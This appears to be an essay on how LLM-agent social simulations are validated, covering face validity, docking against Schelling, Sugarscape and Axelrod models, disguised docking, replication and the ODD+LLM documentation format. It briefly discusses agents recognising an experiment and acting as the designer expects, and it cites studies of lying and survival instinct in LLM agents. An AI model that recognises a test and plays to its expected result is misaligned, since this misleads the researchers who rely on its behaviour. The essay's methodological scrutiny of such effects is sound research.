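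Park and colleagues also examined the village as a whole. At the start, only the agent Isabella knew about the Valentine's Day party Isabella was planning, and only the agent Sam knew about Sam's candidacy for mayor. Two days later, 13 agents knew about the party and eight about the candidacy. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from 50 (16.7% of all pairs) to 222 (74%). Of the 12 agents invited to the party, five came. Park and colleagues traced each agent's claim to know about the party or the candidacy to a conversation in its memory, so the agents had not made up the news.

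So information did spread from agent to agent. We don't know whether it spread as it would among people, because Park and colleagues had no human village to compare it with. In a real village of 25, perhaps everyone would have heard about the party by midday. The lack of a comparison matters little for games, one of the main uses they had in mind, because game characters need only seem alive. But they also suggest using such agents to test social theories, and for that, how fast news spreads could matter a great deal.

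### What 35 studies counted as validation

Many later studies relied on similar evidence. Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, on March 27, 2025, and found 209 papers. They also checked the reference lists of relevant papers. They kept the 35 studies in which a language model generated the behavior of several agents, the agents affected one another, and the aim was to simulate human social behavior. These criteria excluded studies of simulated people who answer alone, including the interview-based simulations that optimists about the method often cite. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have classified some differently.

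They sorted the validation methods into five kinds and recorded whether each paper used a method as its main evidence or as a supplement. Some papers had more than one main method, so the first column of numbers adds up to 41.

| What the simulation was checked against | Main method | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgment by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
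| Data from humans | 12 | 4 |
| Similar models | 2 | 5 |
| Its own internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The most common method was to look for a familiar pattern, such as echo chambers or the friendship paradox (most people have fewer friends than their friends do). A simulation can pass this check just because its language model reproduces the pattern from its training data. Comparisons with similar models can only be as good as those models. For example, Larooij and Törnberg describe a cheaper successor to Smallville whose designers compared its agents' answers with those of the original and concluded that believability had not obviously suffered, but the evidence for the original was itself largely that it seemed believable.

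Comparisons with human data gave more precise results. In a simulation of Reddit, Yang and colleagues tested for the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes sway later users. The agents showed the effect, but more strongly than people did. Someone reading only the simulated threads would have seen a realistic herd effect and could not have told that it was too strong.

Of the 35 studies, 15 relied only on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main method. Roughly half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older agent-based models. They then asked whether the evidence was good enough, using a yardstick with three parts:

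- **Purpose alignment:** the check must address the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is meant to inform.
- **External grounding:** the evidence must come from human data or from experimental benchmarks registered in advance, and not from face validity alone.
- **Robustness:** the result must hold over several runs and, where feasible, when key settings change.

Few studies came close to meeting all three. Even those with human data often compared the wrong thing. For example, realistic posts are weak evidence that a simulation correctly shows how a feed algorithm changes what people share. Comparing sharing behavior would be a better test. Most studies also reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg partly blame the cost, and estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a language model cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, or $100 with the more capable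 GPT-4.1. Cost is a good reason not to test hundreds of settings, but ten runs at the lower price would have cost $50, so it is a poor reason to run a small simulation only once.

By this standard, Smallville suits its purpose if that purpose is a game. It has little external grounding, because the only human comparison was with crowdworkers role-playing its characters. Its village-level results come from a single two-day simulation.

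### Fluent text passes too easily

Looking at a rule-based simulation is useful partly because bugs tend to cause visibly wrong behavior. If a programmer mixes up two variables, agents may walk through walls or spend money they don't have. A language model, however, is trained to continue text plausibly, and it will do so whether the prompt is faulty or correct. Suppose a bug gives the persona of a retired teacher to an agent that should be a young soldier. The agent will talk like a retired teacher, probably convincingly, and a judge who reads only its posts will find nothing wrong.

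A simulated person's answers can also sound plausible without matching the real person's views, and a reader who doesn't know that person would struggle to notice the difference. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins, which are simulations of particular individuals, did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

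Untrained judges are also bad at recognizing machine-written text, as Clark and colleagues found in 2021, before ChatGPT existed (cited in Larooij and Törnberg). Researchers do find differences when they measure the text. Language models write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do, and a 2025 computational analysis by Pagan and colleagues (also cited in Larooij and Törnberg) found substantial differences in syntax. Extra training to make the models write more like people did not easily remove these differences.

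One way to run such a computational Turing test is to train a classifier on some of the human and simulated messages and test it on the rest. If the classifier sorts no more than 50% of them correctly, it has found no difference. A program has a big advantage over a human judge because it can use thousands of messages. Suppose 60% of simulated messages are polite and 50% of human ones are. A judge who relies on politeness will sort single messages correctly at best 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. With 10,000 messages of each kind, the difference of ten percentage points is about 14 times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance.

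A computational test is therefore much better than a human reader at detecting assistant-like behavior. It can also be too strict, because the differences it detects matter only if they affect the result. A simulation whose agents write overlong sentences may still be right about who reposts what, and perfect sentences would not guarantee that it was.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers ask a language model whether the simulation looks realistic, which is cheaper than paying people to judge it. Several of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed used GPT-4 to rate realism or coherence. One used it to tell machine answers from human ones, although earlier research had suggested that language models may be unreliable at this.

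Larooij and Törnberg object that the method is circular, most obviously when a model rates its own output. They cite 2024 research in which language models favored their own text and were poorly calibrated. Newer models may well be better judges, but they could still share a bias with the agents. If the judge and the agents both learned from similar text that friendly, reasonable replies are normal, the judge will approve of the friendliness that makes a simulated forum unrealistic.

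Language models have matched human raters in some tasks. Larooij and Törnberg take this as a warning about untrained human judgment rather than a reason to use language models as raters. That seems a little harsh, because a language model could be quite useful for narrow questions with a checkable answer, such as whether an agent contradicted its own persona. Researchers can first test it on examples with planted contradictions. Asking it whether a conversation looks real would be a much worse use.

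### Reading how agents decide

Face validity is easier to defend when judges read how agents reach their decisions, not just what they do. Designers can have an agent write out its reasoning before it acts. For example, two agents might both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, one writing that its neighbor helped it last round and the other that this is a famous game in which cooperation pays off over repeated rounds. Only the written reasoning reveals that the second agent has recognized the experiment. Something similar has happened in practice, with agents citing balance theory, a theory of how friendships and hostilities settle into stable patterns, in their reasoning.

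Reasoning traces can also show that the designer steered the result. If agents keep explaining their suspicion of strangers by repeating a line from their personas, the designer put the suspicion there. A chart of falling trust in the village would look the same whether the suspicion was written into the personas or developed during the simulation.

Smallville offers some indirect support for close reading. Park and colleagues read through the agents' conversations, memories and actions and found problems that the believability ratings don't reveal. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event that didn't suit its character, and later claimed to be very interested in literature. Yuriko described a neighbor named Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the base model's training data included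 the 18th-century economist. Tom said it was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party. Some agents walked into shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training as an assistant made the agents too cooperative, and identifying a possible cause like this is more useful than a slightly higher believability rating.

Written reasoning is only text from the same base model, and it may leave out what drove the decision. An agent that names the theory under test has almost certainly recognized it, but agents can also recognize it without naming it. Readers should choose traces at random, because a designer who picks the most interesting ones can make nearly any simulation look good or bad. A run with 100 agents and 15 rounds can produce 1,500 traces, more than most people will read, but a small random sample is usually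 enough to find a common problem. If 5% of the traces mention the theory, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

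## Can language-model agents reproduce a simulation that is already understood?

Docking compares a simulation with a second model that modelers already understand, run under equivalent conditions. This comparison is more exact than reading an agent's reasoning, which a reader can compare only with their own idea of how people think. If language-model agents follow Schelling's rule on Schelling's board and no segregation appears, the modeler has found a problem without collecting any data from people.

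### Docking Sugarscape with Axelrod's culture model

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) called the method "docking," after the docking of spacecraft. They kept a log of their work. They started from a model that Axelrod, a political scientist, had built to study whether cultural differences can last when neighbors keep copying one another.

Each square of Axelrod's grid holds a village that never moves. A village has several cultural attributes, such as dress or religious practice. In the main version it has five, and each starts with one of 15 values at random. The program then repeats three steps:

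1. It picks a village at random, and one of that village's neighbors to the north, south, east or west.
2. It picks one of the five attributes at random.
3. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first village copies the neighbor's value for another attribute, one on which they differ. Otherwise nothing happens.

Villages that share three of the five values therefore interact 60% of the time, and villages that share none never interact. The run ends when every pair of neighbors shares either all five values or none. Axelrod counted the regions of identical villages that remained. Surprisingly, as the territory grows, the number of regions first rises and then falls.

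Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, is a much more complex simulation. Its agents look for sugar, eat it, reproduce, trade, fight and catch diseases. They also have cultural attributes, but an active agent passes these to its neighbors regardless of how similar they are.

To make the conditions equivalent, Epstein and Axtell stopped the agents from moving, cut their vision to the four adjacent squares and put an agent on every square. They replaced Sugarscape's wraparound landscape with a bounded square and its cultural rule with Axelrod's. Two months later, Axtell noticed that Sugarscape was still changing the neighbor, whereas Axelrod's model changes the active village. Villages on the edge have fewer neighbors, so they would have changed less often than others under Sugarscape's version. Axtell corrected this before producing the results for publication.

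Axtell and colleagues knowingly left one difference between Sugarscape and Axelrod's program. Sugarscape shuffles its list of agents and works through it, so every agent acts once before any acts again. Axelrod's program draws a village at random each time. In 400 random draws from 400 villages, about 37% of the villages never get a turn and 26% get more than one, though Axtell and colleagues thought the difference was small.

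Nine of the twelve comparisons used a 10 × 10 grid with varying numbers of attributes and values, and ten runs of each model. The other three used grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20, with 40 runs of each model. The two models' results were statistically indistinguishable in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Agreement was easy to reach in five of those eleven, because every run of both models ended with a single culture.

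The two models failed to match on the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape only 9.23. Axtell and colleagues compared the models at each of three grid sizes using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two models' shares of runs that ended with at most a given number of regions. With 40 runs of each model, a gap above 0.304 is significant at the usual 5% level. The gap was 0.225 on the smallest grid and 0.175 on the middle one, but 0.5 on the largest.

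Axelrod spent five and a half hours on possible explanations, including bugs in either program, and the order in which agents were activated emerged as the likely cause. Axtell then spent ten minutes changing Sugarscape to draw agents at random. Its average on the 20 × 20 grid rose to 14.8, and all twelve comparisons passed. Axtell and colleagues think Sugarscape's original order gave agents more equal influence, which let their cultures converge further. They did not test that explanation separately, but the effect of the change is good evidence that the order mattered.

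After docking the models, the researchers could switch Sugarscape's other features back on. When 100 agents could move around looking for sugar, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. When agents met at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with one culture. The lasting diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depends on villages staying where they are, which his model alone could not have shown. The exercise took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37, not counting the writing.

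### What counts as the same result

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement. Numerical identity means that both models give exactly the same numbers, which modelers generally can't expect when the models involve chance. Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests can't distinguish the two sets of results. Relational equivalence means that both models show the same relationships among their results. Before the repair, Sugarscape already had relational equivalence with Axelrod's model across the three grid sizes, because its number of regions also rose and then fell. That would have been enough to study only the rise and fall, but not to predict how many regions a large territory would keep.

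Ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to showing distributional equivalence. They assume no difference and reject that assumption only on strong evidence, so a researcher with little data will usually conclude that two models agree. With five attributes and ten values, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions and Sugarscape 5.3, but ten runs of each were too few to rule out chance. The gap of 0.5 on the 20 × 20 grid would also have been statistically insignificant with ten runs, because the critical value rises above 0.6. Axtell and colleagues recognized that this gives researchers an incentive to use small samples.

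They proposed using an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher states in advance how large a difference would matter, and the models pass only if the data rule out a difference that large.

Suppose agents in a rule-based Schelling model end up with 80% similar neighbors on average, and agents in a language-model version with 78%. In both versions, the standard deviation between runs is 10 percentage points. The researcher has decided that differences under 5 points are unimportant. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/*n*). The versions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so versions that really differ by 5 points or more would pass at most about 5% of the time. The table assumes an observed difference of 2 points for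 every value of *n*.

| Runs of each version | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.8 to 9.8 | No significant difference | Fail |
| 100 | −0.3 to 4.3 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 400 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Significant difference | Pass |

The ordinary test detects no difference with ten runs, although the true difference could be almost 10 points. With 400 runs, it detects a real difference that is too small to matter.

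Simulation results often don't follow a bell curve, so Axtell and colleagues suggested calculating the interval by bootstrapping, or resampling the existing runs many times to see how much the difference varies. The example compares only averages, so for language-model agents a researcher should set a second margin for the spread, to detect homogeneity.

### Language-model versions of Schelling's model and Sugarscape

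Blando and colleagues gave one Schelling agent a language model. This experiment is a docking in a strict sense, because the versions with and without the language model differ only in how that agent counts similar neighbors. The board had 20 × 20 squares, and agents wanted at least 70% similar neighbors. Blando and colleagues used statistical model checking, in which software keeps running a simulation until its estimates reach a chosen precision. Both versions reached that precision after 20 runs.

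That stopping rule controls the precision of each estimate, not the chance of missing a difference between the two versions. The shares of satisfied agents matched, but a single agent could hardly have changed them. Checking the language model's counts of similar neighbors against the true counts would have been a much sharper comparison. The model was called 61 times in each run, so the program could have checked 1,220 counts across the 20 runs.

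Only one agent had a language model because each call took about 7.3 seconds. If all of the roughly 320 agents had used the model, one call at a time, the 20 runs would have taken about 33 days.

*SocioVerse2* gives every agent a language model in ten classic simulations, including Schelling's model and Sugarscape. In each simulation, the rule-based and language-model agents receive the same information and choose from the same kinds of action. The rule-based version ran ten times, and the versions with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B ran three times each. All three models were fairly old by September 2026.

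| | Schelling's model | Sugarscape |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 810 | 200 |
| Steps | 30 | 100 |
| Main settings | 30 × 30 grid; agents want 30% similar neighbors | Agents burn 1–4 units of sugar per step and see 1–6 squares |
| Measures | Satisfied agents at the start; satisfied agents at the end | Average wealth; survivors; inequality of wealth |

For each measure, *SocioVerse2* takes the average of the ten rule-based runs as the reference value. If a run's results are *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and the reference values are *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, the run's consistency score is

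1 − √[(1/*m*) Σ ((*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)/*r*ᵢ)²],

so a perfect match scores 1. Averaged over the ten simulations, individual rule-based runs scored 0.911, DeepSeek-V3 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. Schelling's model was the most stable of the ten, with every version scoring within a few hundredths of the others near the top of the scale. The clearest difficulties were in the Prisoner's Dilemma, opinion dynamics and flocking, not in Sugarscape.

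These scores are less impressive than they look. One of the two measures for Schelling's model is the number of satisfied agents at the start, which the program fixes before any agent acts. It is hard to score badly on the other, because on a random board with two equal groups, about 83% of agents already have at least 30% similar neighbors. If everyone is satisfied at the end of the rule-based runs, agents that never moved would score about 0.88. Measuring how segregated the final board is would have been a better test.

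The score also doesn't distinguish consistent bias from random variation. Suppose the reference value for average wealth is 100. Rule-based runs that end at 90 and 110 each score 0.90, and so do language-model runs that all end at 110. Too little variation between runs can raise the score. In the Minority Game, where agents try to pick the less popular of two options, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the rule-based version because their runs were closer to the rule-based average than individual rule-based runs were. With three runs this could be luck, but in a test of distributional equivalence, so little variation could count as a failure. *SocioVerse2* therefore offers decent evidence of relational equivalence but little evidence of distributional equivalence.

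Three runs is a small number for simulations this cheap. If every agent decides at every step, a Schelling run takes 24,300 calls, which would cost about $1.20 at the lowest June 2025 prices mentioned earlier.

*SocioVerse2* also compares how the Schelling versions reach their final state, in a smaller experiment with a threshold of three-eighths. (It lists 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, which leaves no empty squares to move to, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.) When the language model received the same neighborhood statistics as the rule, every agent was satisfied by step 12, as in the rule-based version. When it received a description in ordinary language and a persona that weighed the cost of moving, the agents took until step 18 to reach the same segregated pattern. For someone studying how quickly neighborhoods change, this difference is a failed docking, though people also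 hesitate to move, so the slower version might be more realistic.

Docking is much less informative if researchers adjust the simulation until it matches. *Eco3S* (2026) describes a system that builds simulations automatically. In its version of Schelling's model, the dissimilarity index rose from 0.29 to 0.74 and the share of similar neighbors from 0.53 to 0.75. But the system includes an AI analyst that compares results with the expected behavior and, when they differ, suggests changes to the settings or prompts. The system then reruns the simulation until the results are good enough. A match produced that way shows that some combination of prompts and settings gives the expected answer. To test whether that combination works more generally, researchers should freeze it and dock the simulation under conditions that played no part in the adjustment.

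### Is it circular to check one model against another?

Schelling's model and Sugarscape are simplified accounts of society, so a simulation that agrees with them may still be wrong about people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 language-model simulations, calls validation against such models "model-to-model" circularity. By its criteria, only 36% of the simulations with enough information to judge used real-world data as their reference. According to the audit, agreement with theory is a necessary first step but isn't enough to support claims about human behavior.

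Axtell and colleagues wrote in 1996 that equivalence testing "would not replace external validity assessment." They wanted to know whether one model could reproduce another's results and which differences in design mattered. Researchers can answer those questions by docking, without human data. Docking also revealed an effect of activation order that a comparison with real cultures would have been very unlikely to isolate.

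"Necessary" seems too strong, though. If language-model agents behave differently from what Schelling's rule predicts, the rule may be the worse description of people. In the Chicago simulation described earlier, *SocioVerse2* found that language-model agents came closer to the real pattern of segregation than threshold rules did. A failed docking shows that the two models differ, but the researcher still has to find out which one is wrong.

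Equivalent conditions are also hard to define for an agent without an explicit rule. If the prompt tells the agent to move when fewer than 30% of its neighbors are similar, agreement with the original simulation shows that the base model can follow an instruction and do some arithmetic. This is useful verification but hardly evidence about human preferences. If the prompt leaves the preference to the base model, the two versions no longer share a threshold, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers from them.

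*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) avoids this problem by not requiring an exact match. It puts rule-based and language-model agents in the same game about sustainability, where they choose how much to produce and whether to attack. The rule-based agents' preferences vary at random from run to run, so researchers can look for simple rules whose overall results resemble those of the language model. This shows whether the language model's collective behavior needs a complicated explanation, though it doesn't reveal how the model decides.

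A simpler model can also show that the language model contributes very little. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticize an experiment in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and the population settled on one word. They found that the program itself removed an agent's other words after a match, which made the matched word more likely to win later. Docking the experiment with a model whose agents choose at random from their remaining words would show how much of the agreement comes from this removal.

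### When the agents have read about the answer

Docking is harder to trust with language-model agents than with rule-based ones, because their training data may describe the reference model. The best reference models are the ones modelers understand thoroughly, and textbooks discuss those most. An agent trained on descriptions of Schelling's model can help produce segregation by moving toward its own group even when the rule doesn't require it. Changing a few names is unlikely to prevent this. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) uses a version of Sugarscape with energy in place of sugar, but *The PIMMUR Principles* still lists it as an experiment whose origin language models can easily infer.

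A disguised docking would use settings where recalling the famous result and simulating correctly lead to different outcomes. To find them, the designer first runs rule-based versions and looks for settings where the famous result fails. Candidates could come from *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025), which tests 54 slightly different sets of rules and finds that they have zero, one or two phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in the overall pattern. The nearly full board that Bemthuis and colleagues tested would be another candidate.

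Next the designer changes the story, for example by turning the residents into radio operators on a ridge who use one of two frequencies and relocate if too few adjacent stations share theirs. Rule-based agents behave as before, since their code never used the names. The designer then runs the language-model agents in four versions, combining both the familiar and the disguised story with textbook and unusual settings. If they match the rule-based agents under textbook settings but segregate under unusual settings where the rule-based agents do not, recall is a good explanation. If they match in all four versions, recall of the textbook result cannot explain the match. If they fail to match only when the story is disguised, the new story may be the problem.

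Nobody seems to have published a docking study that disguised a whole simulated society, but researchers have disguised smaller games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turns tic-tac-toe into a contest to collect three numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15. The nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15, so the same strategy works in both games. Models could often adapt their play to such versions, which suggests that they weren't relying only on memorized positions. However, they still named tic-tac-toe in some of their reasoning summaries, despite the disguise.

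*FAIRGAME* (2025) retold the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed high, and the models correctly identified the game when asked. Barrie and Törnberg expect models to recognize most disguised games, because unusual words don't hide a game's structure. They suggest inventing a game that the model has definitely never seen, though it would also have to represent some human behavior worth studying. Running Schelling's model with unusual settings helps even if the agent recognizes the model, since it can't recall a result that nobody has published.

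Disguising a simulation can also change the agents' behavior. *Lomekwi* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover how tools work, first replaced object names with invented words such as "mifkand." The agents solved 24 of 40 episodes, but the words prompted the base model to make up a fantasy game, with hints and victory messages that the program had never produced. The agents solved no episodes with another set of labels, which were hard to remember and reproduce. A disguised docking therefore needs several disguises. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) has a suitable design, in which investigations of a disease outbreak and a diamond theft have the same stages, locations and kinds of action.

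*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* comes closest to offering an unfamiliar Schelling target with a known answer. It places 225 agents in nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent is most satisfied when its block is half full, and satisfaction falls more slowly above that point than below it. The best arrangement for everyone is 25 agents per block, but selfish moves can prevent it. An agent that leaves a block of 20 for a block of 27 raises its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers everyone else's by a total of 1.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently pursued the collective good, while o1-mini and o3-mini put their own satisfaction first by default. The outcome therefore depends on the base model, and a docking done with one would provide little evidence about the others.

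### Which of the seven failures docking catches

Docking works well for detecting a change in the base model. A lab can keep a few reference simulations with fixed prompts and margins and rerun them whenever the provider updates the model. Docking can also detect assistant-like conduct if the reference model requires selfishness or conflict, as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the model of civil violence in *SocioVerse2* do. Schelling's model is a poor choice for this because its agents only need to move house, which polite agents can also do.

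Docking reveals homogeneity among language-model agents only if the agents in the reference model vary and the researcher compares the spread of behavior in the two models. Schelling's agents all follow one rule, so identical language-model agents could match them perfectly. The researcher will also miss sensitivity to surface form unless they repeat the docking with different wordings.

Ordinary docking does not guard against steering and may encourage it, because the easiest way to match a rule is to write it into the prompt. It does not guard against recall either, because an agent passes if it reproduces the textbook result from memory. Disguised docking under unusual settings should catch recall of that result. It is less reliable against experiment recognition, because an agent may realize the story is a disguise, infer what the designer expects and act accordingly.

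## Can someone else rebuild the simulation and get the same result?

When a second team rebuilds a published simulation, the new version often gives different numbers at first, and the team then has to find out why. Replication may therefore be no easier than docking, which compares two different models.

### Rebuilding the ethnocentrism model

Wilensky and Rand (2007) describe one such search step by step in *Making Models Match*. They rebuilt Robert Axelrod and Ross Hammond's model of how ethnocentrism can spread, in which an ethnocentric agent helps agents of its own group and refuses to help others.

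The agents live on a 50 × 50 grid. Each has one of four colors and two fixed habits: whether it helps neighbors of its own color, and whether it helps neighbors of other colors. Every time step has four stages:

1. An immigrant with random traits arrives on an empty square.
2. Each agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and then meets its neighbors. Helping a neighbor costs the helper 1 percentage point of that chance and gives the neighbor 3.
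3. In random order, agents get their chance to place an offspring on an adjacent empty square. The offspring inherits each trait unless it mutates, which happens 0.5% of the time.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%.

Only one of the four possible combinations of habits is ethnocentric, but in Axelrod and Hammond's runs about 76% of agents ended up with it.

Wilensky wrote a first version in the modeling language NetLogo during a talk Axelrod gave in 2003. The original used Java and a different toolkit. The two teams agreed to compare three measures across ten runs of each version.

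| Measure | Original | First rebuild | Final rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Cooperative actions | 74.2% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| Agents with the ethnocentric strategy | 76.3% | 69.1% | 74.7% |

Agents in the first rebuild cooperated too much, and too few of them were ethnocentric. Rand first suspected that the difference came from how neighbors interacted. In the original, agents gave help one at a time, while in Wilensky's version both neighbors decided at once. Rand changed this, but the results stayed the same. Wilensky and Rand then proved that the change could not affect the results, because each agent's gains and losses add up to the same total by the end of the stage either way.

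Next, Rand found a mistake in the measurements. The graduate student who had compared the two versions thought a variable called "cc-count" was the number of cooperative meetings, but it counted altruistic agents. The results still differed after this was corrected.

The next two discoveries did help. Wilensky's version ran reproduction and death before the meetings, so new immigrants could not improve on their 12% before their first opportunity to reproduce. This made the population smaller and the results more variable. Hammond then noticed that the NetLogo version went through the agents in the same order at every step, which always gave the same agents first pick of the empty squares.

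After these repairs, two of the three measures matched, but cooperation still differed significantly. Wilensky and Rand accepted the replication because the original claim was about ethnocentrism, not how much agents cooperate. Their argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result. Ten runs are also too few to show close agreement. For the share of ethnocentric agents, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 4.3 percentage points, so the two versions would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points.

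Axelrod and Hammond's written description of the model included the two details that mattered: the order of the four stages and the random order in which agents reproduce. Wilensky had started from the talk and missed both details.

Wilensky and Rand name six dimensions on which a replication can differ from the original: time, hardware, programming language, toolkit, algorithms and authors. They order these by how likely each is to change the results, with time the least likely. Their own rebuild varied all six. For a language-model simulation, time would have to rank higher, because a company may have changed the base model since the original run. The base model would also be a seventh dimension.

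### When the numbers return but the explanation fails

Replication can also overturn a published finding. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt a model that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature* in 2001. Each of its 100 agents has a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. In each generation, an agent meets a few others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. With each donation, the giver loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1. The program then compares each agent with a randomly chosen one and copies the higher scorer into the next generation. Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to similar agents can establish cooperation even if no agent ever returns a favor.

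Edmonds and Hales made two independent rebuilds. With three or more meetings per generation, both closely matched the original. With two meetings, 4.3% of encounters led to a donation in the original and 42.6% did in both rebuilds. Since the rebuilds agreed with each other, a mistake in one of them was an unlikely explanation. The results differed because the published description didn't specify what happens when two agents have the same score. The rebuilds chose between them at random. When Edmonds and Hales instead kept the current agent in a tie, the donation rate fell to 4.4%.

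Once they had two rebuilds they could trust, they tested the explanation. They changed the rule so that the difference between tags had to be less than the tolerance, rather than less than or equal to it. Donations stopped at every setting they tried. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance had to donate to any agent with the same tag, and nearly all donations were between agents with identical tags. Adding a little random noise to the tags during copying had a similar effect. At three meetings per generation, the donation rate fell from about 74% to between 1.5% and 5%, depending on how the program broke ties.

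The model showed that agents cooperate with exact copies of themselves when the rules force them to. Edmonds and Hales call this "somewhat less significant" than the original claim. The rebuilt simulation had reproduced most of the published numbers, so a team that stopped after matching them would have confirmed the wrong explanation.

Axelrod's earlier model of social norms had a similar problem. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, got the opposite of the published results by running the model longer or by slightly changing some of its parameters.

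### The ODD protocol

Agent-based modelers introduced the ODD protocol in 2006 to make such gaps less common. It is a standard template for describing a model, and the name stands for Overview, Design concepts, Details. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, give the current version, which has seven elements:

1. Purpose and patterns
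2. Entities, state variables and scales
3. Process overview and scheduling
4. Design concepts
5. Initialization
6. Input data
7. Submodels

In the ethnocentrism model, the order of the four stages belongs under scheduling. The last element, Submodels, contains the equations and algorithms for each process, including any rule for breaking ties, in enough detail for someone else to program them.

Grimm and colleagues admit that many ODD descriptions are still too incomplete for someone else to rebuild the model. Modelers tend to describe the model they have in mind, which is simpler than the one on their computer. Grimm and colleagues suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does."

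A designer cannot write out a prompted agent's decision rule under Submodels. Axelrod and Hammond could state in a sentence when an agent helps its neighbor. Suppose a designer replaces that rule with a language model and writes that "the agent decides whether to help, based on its color and recent meetings." Someone rebuilding the simulation would have to guess the wording of the prompt, how many meetings it lists and in what order, and what the program does if the reply is "It depends." Even if the designer documented all of that, the decision rule would still be missing, because it lies in the base model's billions of numerical weights. The designer can only document what goes into the model, which model it is, and what the program does with the output.

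### The five blocks of ODD+LLM

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, propose a format for this information. They keep the seven original elements and add five blocks.

| Block | What it documents | A question it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | Memory, available actions, tools, communication | Which memories does the program retrieve, and by what formula? |
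| B. Identity | Source, content and exact wording of personas | Do personas change during the run? |
| C. Inference configuration | Model versions, access dates and settings | How random are the model's replies? |
| D. Behavioral submodel | How the program builds each prompt and turns the reply into an action | What happens if the reply is unusable? |
| E. Validation | Reference data, number of runs, variation, controls | Did anyone test a different prompt format? |

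Designers give the persona's exact text in Block B because the text's format alone can change how agents behave. They fill in part of Block C separately for every model in the simulation, including any that rates conversations or searches memories. A paper would be incomplete if it named the agents' base model but not the model that scores their behavior.

Block D replaces Submodels, and the designer fills in most of it once for each kind of call to a language model. The designer first lists the information that goes in and the type of answer that should come out, then describes how the program turns that information into text: the fixed wording, the format of each variable, the order of the parts, how much history to include, and what to cut when the prompt gets too long. A designer who includes "the most relevant memories" also has to state how many.

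The next items cover how the program handles the reply. The designer describes the parser, what counts as a valid answer, how many times the program asks again, what it does after the last failure, and what the other agents see when that happens. The designer also reports how often replies failed and, last, the name and version of any outside software library that does part of this work. For a simple game with one kind of call, a single configuration file can hold the whole block.

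### The naming game

Downes and colleagues tested whether such details matter by rebuilding an experiment that was better documented than most. The experiment, from Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both get 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt lists the agent's last five meetings and its score from those meetings, but doesn't mention the larger group.

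In the simplest version, agents choose between the letters Q and M, and the group eventually settles on one. The payoffs favor neither letter, so without any bias each should win about half the time. In 40 runs with each base model, M won all 40 with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The Claude result is weak evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.) Yet agents with an empty memory chose the two letters about equally often. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 tries.

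Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it appears in the group but not in an agent's first choice. They traced it to how agents respond to their memories. After a success, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a failure it almost always switches. An imbalance appears at the third meeting. Llama 3.1 agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M at this point was 56%. Each additional M makes the next agent to choose M more likely to find a match, so a small lead grows.

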